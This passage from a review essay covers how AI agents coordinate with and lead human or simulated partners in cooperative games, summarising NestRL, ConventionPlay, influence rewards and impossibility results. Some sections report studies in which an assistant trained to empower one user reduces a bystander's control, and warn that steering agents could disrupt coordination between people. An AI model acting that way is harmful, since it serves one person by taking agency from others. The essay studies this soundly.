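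Sheng and Paleja accept that raw influence "need not be task-beneficial", but argue that IBTS connects influence to performance. A team whose members obstruct each other should deliver fewer soups and receive a lower quality score, so the final agent has less incentive to steer towards that team's style.

This reply is reasonable about the score, but a high score can depend on one player doing all the adjusting, as with the self-play agents in Coordination Ring. Sheng and Paleja also warn that a steering agent could disrupt coordination between the people on a team.

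A reward for helping would have to compare how the person fares with and without the agent's action. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, use such a comparison in Honor of Kings, a battle game with teams of five. They first estimate how well a person will achieve their own goals alongside an ordinary agent. They then train the agent to improve on that baseline. The gain from an action a in state s is

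Δ(s, a) = E[ Gᴴ | s, a ] − V(s),

where Gᴴ is the person's future reward for their own goals and V(s) is the baseline.

Suppose someone playing Overcooked enjoys delivering soups and would deliver three more in this game with an ordinary agent. An action that leads to four deliveries has a gain of 1, and one that leads to two has a gain of −1. An agent that received the person's reward would get credit in both cases, including for deliveries the person would have made anyway. Gao and colleagues found that adding the person's reward directly could teach agents the wrong behaviour and weaken their ability to play the game.

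The study included 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. The agent trained on gains brought the less skilled group's results closer to those of the more skilled group, and most participants said it gave them a better experience. These findings are more direct evidence of help than a higher team score. The method still depends on choosing the right goals for the person, and it treats the person's way of playing as fixed while the agent learns.

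When two people are on the team, helping one may hurt the other. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure each person's control by how strongly their actions affect what happens next. They trained a simulated assistant to increase the control of one person, the user, in small grid worlds with movable boxes. Compared with a reference assistant that did not favour the user, this assistant reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. For instance, an assistant could clear the user's path by pushing a box into the bystander's.

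IBTS is less one-sided, because all the players share a reward and the influence reward is an average over teammates. But the average can be high when only one teammate responds, and the formula counts any reduction in the other's response as zero. An agent in a three-player kitchen could earn the influence reward by working closely with one person while ignoring the other's onions. Someone could check whether this happened by counting each person's offers and the agent's responses separately in Sheng and Paleja's recordings of 90 games with two people.

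## Training agents against partners that adapt

An agent can learn to influence its partner without a special reward for influence. If the partner responds to what the agent does, and some responses lead to more deliveries, the agent gets more of the ordinary task reward by prompting those responses. It can't learn this from frozen partners that stick to one plan. But partners that adapt create other problems, because two players who both adjust may never settle on a plan, or may settle on one that nobody else understands.

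### When both players adjust

Suppose a person and an agent have to make the same salad without talking. The person reaches for lettuce and the agent for a tomato. If each switches to the other's choice, they mismatch again, and they can keep swapping until time runs out. If each waits to see what the other wants, neither picks up anything. One of them could solve the problem by sticking to a salad while the other adjusts, but they have no agreed way to decide who does which.

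Two agents that train together can settle how to cooperate, often through signals that only they understand. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and presses one of four buttons. The other player sees only which button was pressed, and either guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and passing earns nothing. Each pair that trains together settles on one of 24 equally good codes. If the guesser uses that code with a stranger whose own code is a random one of the 24, it is right a quarter of the time and loses an average of half a point per round, so it would do better to pass every time.

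Biswas and colleagues found the same weakness in their three-salad kitchen. Agents that trained together delivered a salad in every episode with their own training partner, but in only 18.75% of episodes with partners from other training runs. Some failed even with partners that had settled on the same salad, so different recipe choices don't explain all the failures.

### A limit on every learner

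No learning algorithm can cope with every partner that adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove this with a game that two players repeat forever. In each round they choose from the same N actions, and the learner earns 1 point if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The learner's regret is the average payoff it could have had by always playing the best single action, minus the average payoff it actually gets:

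R = maxₑ V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

Here π is the learner's strategy, φ is the partner's, e is a fixed action, and V is the long-run average payoff. V(e, φ) accounts for how the partner would have reacted to e.

An unforgiving partner could easily cause regret by punishing a single early mistake forever. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider forgiving partners, which they call open-ended. If the learner settles on an action for good, an open-ended partner gives it the same long-run average for that action, whatever happened before. They prove that for any learning algorithm and any N of at least 3, some open-ended partner causes a regret of at least

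½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as we like. The bound is about 0.06 points per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof constructs partners that exploit how a learner chooses its actions. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner cooperates only with the action that the learner was least likely to choose. If the learner never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current action and plays at random until that time has passed. The learner nearly always switches actions before it can see the partner cooperate.

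Unlike the partner in the proof, a person playing a cooking game doesn't know the agent's algorithm and isn't trying to defeat it. For learners that might settle or keep exploring, the partner in the proof may even be one that no computer program could implement. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

In a milder and more realistic form of the difficulty, some partners respond to everything the learner has done so far, as a person with a settled expectation might. If the learner has chosen lettuce for 100 rounds, such a partner may need more than 100 rounds of tomato before it switches, so no fixed trial period is long enough to judge a new plan.

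Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt for sensible reasons. One way to do this is to arrange players in levels. Level-0 players never adapt, level-1 players adapt to level-0 players, and players at higher levels reason about how their partners adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek leave any guarantee that learning will succeed under this assumption to future work.

### From fixed programs to a leader

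NestRL, a training method Biswas and colleagues introduced in 2026, builds on this ordering. They model the agent's problem as an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), in which the agent is uncertain about both the state of the game and how its partner thinks. If S is the set of kitchen states and M₁ is the set of possible level-1 partners, a level-2 agent has to reason about the combinations in S × M₁. Doing this exactly is infeasible, so a neural network with memory learns to summarise the game so far.

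Training proceeds one level at a time:

- Level 0 consists of three hand-written programs, one for each salad. Each works on its own salad and ignores what the other player wants.
- Level 1 consists of agents that learn by reinforcement learning with all three programs. A level-1 agent doesn't know in advance which program it will meet.
- Level 2 is the final agent. It learns with ten level-1 agents that no longer change, and maximises its average return with them.

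At level 1, the sensible strategy is to see which salad the program is making and then join in. The level-1 agents learned to do this, committing to a salad after the program in 85.5% of episodes. Because they are followers, both players can end up standing still if their partner also waits. An agent that trains with followers therefore does better if it chooses first.

Biswas and colleagues recorded who committed first, counting a player's first pickup of an ingredient for the salad the team eventually plated:

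| Agent | Partner | Agent committed first | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level-0 programs | 14.5% | 5 steps after the partner |
| Level 2 | Unseen followers | 79.6% | 5 steps before |
| Baselines, trained only with level 0 | Unseen followers | 23.3–46.0% | 1 to 4 steps after |
| Other designs, trained with followers | Unseen followers | 73.1–93.8% | 4 to 6 steps before |

The followers did respond to the level-2 agent. In episodes that it led, the follower's first ingredient belonged to the agent's salad 84% of the time. This is stronger evidence of influence than the order in which they committed alone.

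The kitchen also gave players 0.5 points the first time they handled an object, which may have encouraged early pickups. But the level-1 agents had the same incentive and usually committed second, so the difference probably comes from the training partners. The baselines are effectively followers too, because they trained with the same programs. Two equally patient followers would each commit first about half the time, so committing first 46% of the time doesn't indicate unusual passivity, but 23% does.

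Teams succeeded about as often whichever player led, but this comparison excludes episodes in which the team plated nothing. It therefore leaves out the deadlocks that a leader is supposed to prevent, so leading may still help.

### The theorem on private signals

Biswas and colleagues also prove that training in levels keeps private signals from developing. They call a pair of policies a signalling convention if it relies on arbitrary behaviour that has no use in the task, and if neither policy is compatible with any other successful pair. Their theorem states that no agent at any level will learn such a convention, under three assumptions:

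- The level-0 programs contain no private signals.
- Each learner finds a policy with the highest possible average return over at least two partners, drawn at random. Some policy must also exist that does as well as possible with every one of those partners.
- The partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

If one policy can do as well as possible with every partner, then a learner with the highest average must do as well as possible with each. A level-1 learner therefore succeeds with programs that use no private signals. A policy based on a private signal could succeed only with a partner that shared the signal, so the level-1 learner can't have such a policy. The same reasoning then applies to level 2 and every level above it.

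The second assumption is very hard to meet. An agent that has to find out which partner it has will usually lose time and do slightly worse than a specialist that knew from the start. The trained agent also succeeded in only about 95% of episodes with its own training partners, which is short of the optimum the theorem requires. The definition also excludes much of the problem in advance, because it says that a private signal works with only one kind of partner. An agent could still rely on quirks that its ten followers happened to share.

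The experiments provide better support. The level-2 agent's success rate fell by 13.5 percentage points with followers it had not met in training, compared with 81.25 points for the agents that trained together. Part of that advantage could come from training with more varied partners, since each jointly trained agent had learned with only one.

### Success with unseen followers

To separate the training method from the design of the network, Biswas and colleagues trained six designs in two ways, either with the level-0 programs or with followers. They then tested each design with unseen followers in the three-salad kitchen:

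| Design | How it keeps track of its partner | Success after level-0 training | Success after training with followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL | Learned summary of the game so far | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | The same summary, plus a reward for identifying the partner | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | General-purpose memory | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Memory that it also uses to predict the partner, cleared after each episode | 50% | 70% |
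| LIAMx | The same as LIAM, but never cleared during a round | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Learned summary of the previous episode | 44% | 68% |

All six improved, and three scored higher than NestRL's own design, though PACE did so by only one point. The choice of training partners therefore matters more than any special feature of the NestRL network. Memory also appears to matter. LIAMx, which differs from LIAM only in remembering earlier episodes with the same partner, did 22 points better than LIAM after training with followers but 15 points worse after training with the fixed programs.

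Biswas and colleagues reported significant gains for all six designs except PACE and LILI when they compared results partner by partner. The ranking of the designs is less reliable than the gains, because the researchers tested each design with followers of its own design.

Their choice of test partners may also have enlarged the gains. They selected followers for training and testing that did badly when paired with each other, which made the test partners less familiar to the level-2 agent. But the selection may have lowered the score of an agent trained only with level 0 too, because that agent is itself a kind of follower. The unseen followers had learned in the same way as the training ones, and *ZSC-Eval* warns about this kind of similarity.

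The pattern carried over to a second game, Level-Based Foraging, in which two players must stand beside the same fruit and collect it at the same time. The level-2 agent succeeded 86% of the time with unseen followers, compared with 58% for the best baseline. It also succeeded 94% of the time with fixed partners, so learning to lead didn't stop it from following.

An agent can lead willing followers without this training. Biswas and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6.1 a description of the kitchen and a set of ready-made skills, such as fetching or chopping an ingredient. With no practice with any partner, the model succeeded in 89% of episodes with the followers, compared with 82% for NestRL.

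### Testing what a partner can do

Leading is harder in the six-salad kitchen, where the agent doesn't know which two salads its partner can make. GPT-6.1 succeeded 33% of the time, rising from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. The level-2 agent reached 77%, and the baselines reached 28% to 41%. In this kitchen, the researchers trained the baselines only with level-0 programs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the network design.

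Biswas and colleagues describe the agent's first pickup as a probe. If the ingredient suits the partner, the partner typically picks up a suitable one within 12 steps; otherwise, this takes about 29 steps. The agent can therefore learn something from the delay about what its partner can do. The agent almost never put its own ingredient on the shared plate, a step it can't easily undo, before the partner had handled a suitable one.

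The agent was much worse at recovering from a bad first choice:

| After an unsuitable first pickup | Share of these episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switched to a suitable ingredient | 61% | 21% |
| The agent did not switch | 39% | 0% |

Overall, it rescued only about 13% of these episodes. Lack of time is probably one reason. An episode lasts 80 steps, and waiting 29 of them for a reaction leaves little time to fetch, chop, plate and deliver another salad.

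The overall success rate is high because the agent's first choice was seldom wrong. Its first pickup suited the partner in 87% of episodes, while a random choice would be right only a third of the time. Memory could explain this. If the agent chose at random in the first of its five episodes with a partner and then always remembered what had worked, it would be right (1/3 + 4)/5 of the time, which is also 87%. Biswas and colleagues don't give figures for each episode, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the probe mainly benefits later episodes, and a person would have to put up with a poor first attempt.

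When its partner never acted, the agent still picked up an ingredient in every episode, and in 56% of episodes it tried ingredients for different kinds of partner, so it doesn't need a cue to start. But the small reward for handling new objects may have encouraged some of this searching.

### Games with people

Twenty-five people recruited online each played two rounds of five 40-second episodes with the NestRL agent and two with the PACE agent, all in the three-salad kitchen. PACE had apparently trained only with fixed programs, so the study compares an agent that learned to lead (NestRL) with one that learned to follow.

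Teams with the NestRL agent delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (p = .024). (By coincidence, the NestRL agent also led its simulated followers 79.6% of the time.) Results varied greatly from person to person, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 4 to 51 percentage points. The NestRL agent was probably the better partner, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

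Deliveries also became more frequent over the five episodes of a round when people were paired with NestRL, but stayed roughly constant when they were paired with PACE (p = .008 for the difference in trend). Biswas and colleagues attribute this to the agent adapting to the person. The person may equally have been learning to interpret the agent's behavior, and delivery rates alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

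People rated both agents on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | NestRL | PACE | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hurried the person felt | 4.92 | 6.64 | .001 |
| How well the agent adapted | 4.42 | 2.56 | .018 |
| How proactive the agent was | 4.24 | 2.92 | .071 |

The 1.3-point difference in proactiveness ratings was not significant, but it is too large to take as evidence that people saw no difference, and a study with 25 participants could easily have missed a real effect. Participants rated how proactive the partner was "in completing the task", so they may have considered chopping and delivering as well as choosing the salad.

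The published results don't include who committed first in these games. This omission is serious because participants were told that an episode would count only if the team delivered the recipe containing the ingredient they had picked up. That gave them a reason to hold on to their choice, or to wait for the agent's before making one. An agent could therefore have succeeded by following people who held on to their choice or by leading people who waited. The ratings also don't settle whether people want to be led. A comparison with a NestRL-trained PACE agent, which did equally well in simulation, would have been a better test of the training method.

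### Leading and giving way

A person may be unable or unwilling to follow the agent's plan. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, compare the situation to two strangers who each speak several languages and try a few before settling on one. They judge an agent π with a partner p by its coordination efficiency,

η = J(π, p) / J*(p),

where J*(p) is the highest return that any agent could achieve with that partner. The agent therefore loses nothing if the partner can't manage the best plan of all, only if it misses the best plan that the partner can manage.

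Sriraman and colleagues' method, ConventionPlay, resembles NestRL but trains the final agent with a mixture of fixed partners and followers. Each follower knows some but not all of the possible conventions. The agent has to find out whether its partner can change conventions, and follow the partner's convention if it can't. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, they tested this in a game where two players meet at one of several landmarks of different value. With followers, the agent's efficiency was 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative.

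A longer version from October 2026 adds Task-Relay, in which two players build an object by one of five methods. Sriraman and colleagues report average returns on a scale where 100 is the highest possible in each game. The table covers games in which every convention had a different value, and uses the better of ConventionPlay's two variants:

| Game | ConventionPlay with followers | Best alternative with followers | ConventionPlay with fixed partners | Best alternative with fixed partners |
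|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 52.6 | 48.1 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 66.1 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Task-Relay | 53.7 | 14.5 | 44.7 | 44.3 |

The biggest difference is in Task-Relay, where other agents often deadlocked, each repeating harmless actions until the other committed. The NestRL agent avoids this by committing first.

Trying to lead a partner that can't change wastes time. In the matching game, ConventionPlay spent 3 to 6 of the 20 rounds holding out for a better convention, while most other agents gave way within 1 to 3. The table shows that this lowered its score very little. In Task-Relay, when the methods were equally valuable or only some stood out, it scored about 7 points less with fixed partners than the best alternative.

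Two leaders can also coordinate poorly with each other. In the April version of the matching game with unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay agents were only 60% efficient when paired with copies of themselves. SyKLRBR, an older method that also trains agents in levels, reached 92%. Sriraman and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it suggests that ConventionPlay agents may have trouble with people who also like to lead. Neither version of the study tested the agents with people.

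### Earlier work on leading strangers

Research on leading unfamiliar teammates is older than these training methods. In *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) studied how an agent that knows the task better can steer its teammate towards the best joint result. In this line of work, the leader knows the payoffs and how the teammate reacts, and calculates its actions instead of learning them.

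An example from Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, illustrates the calculation. Both players receive the number shown, and the follower always chooses the best reply to the leader's previous action:

| | Follower plays 0 | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 | Follower plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 0 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Leader plays 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
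| Leader plays 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Leader plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Both players start at action 0, and the best outcome earns the team 10 points. If the leader jumps straight to action 3, the team earns 1 point while the follower is still at 0, then 10 once the follower moves. That loses 9 points compared with earning 10 from the start. The team loses less if the leader moves gradually. The leader first plays 1, which earns 6 points, and the follower moves to 1. The leader then plays 2, which earns 8 points, the follower moves to 3, and the leader joins it there. These two steps fall short of 10 by 4 and 2 points, for a total loss of 6.

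With one follower of this kind, the leader can always reach the best outcome. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that the leader may be unable to do so with two followers. In one of their games, the team can earn 20 points but gets stuck at 8, because each follower's best reply is to keep its current action as long as the other does.

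A wrong guess about a teammate can also do lasting harm. In a four-player example from Agmon and colleagues, the leader mistakes another leader for a simple follower, and the team gets stuck earning an average of 3.5 points per round instead of 20. Their algorithm, REACT, weights each possible outcome by its probability. If the teammate is another leader with probability 0.8, the action suited to a leader is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 points per round, and the action suited to a follower is worth 6.8. Such traps were very rare in randomly generated games, and in this model they don't arise with only one teammate.

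A team of two can get stuck in real tasks that include irreversible steps. In the six-salad kitchen, no episode succeeded after the NestRL agent plated an ingredient that its partner couldn't use.

### Leading where nobody can work alone

All the salads in these kitchens require cooperation, so the commit-first results don't show that an agent will offer help when it could work alone. Someone has to pick up an ingredient on the agent's side. An agent that does this early gives up nothing it could have earned alone, and it can still swap the ingredient if the partner doesn't respond. In Counter Circuit, by contrast, an agent that puts an onion on the middle counter spends time it could have used to make soup by itself.

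Researchers could try training in levels in Counter Circuit, but the result would depend on the hand-written programs at level 0. If those programs cooked alone, the level-1 agents would probably learn to do the same, and the level-2 agent would have no partner that accepts its offers. If some programs passed onions, the level-1 agents would have good reason to learn to collect them, and the level-2 agent would then train with partners that use what it puts down. In the earlier example, where working alone earns 3 points, an offer to partners that accept 84% of the time would earn about 4.4 on average.

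The level-1 agents from such an experiment would also be worth testing with people, because they would have practised collecting a partner's onions. Most agents in Counter Circuit failed to collect the onions that people offered.
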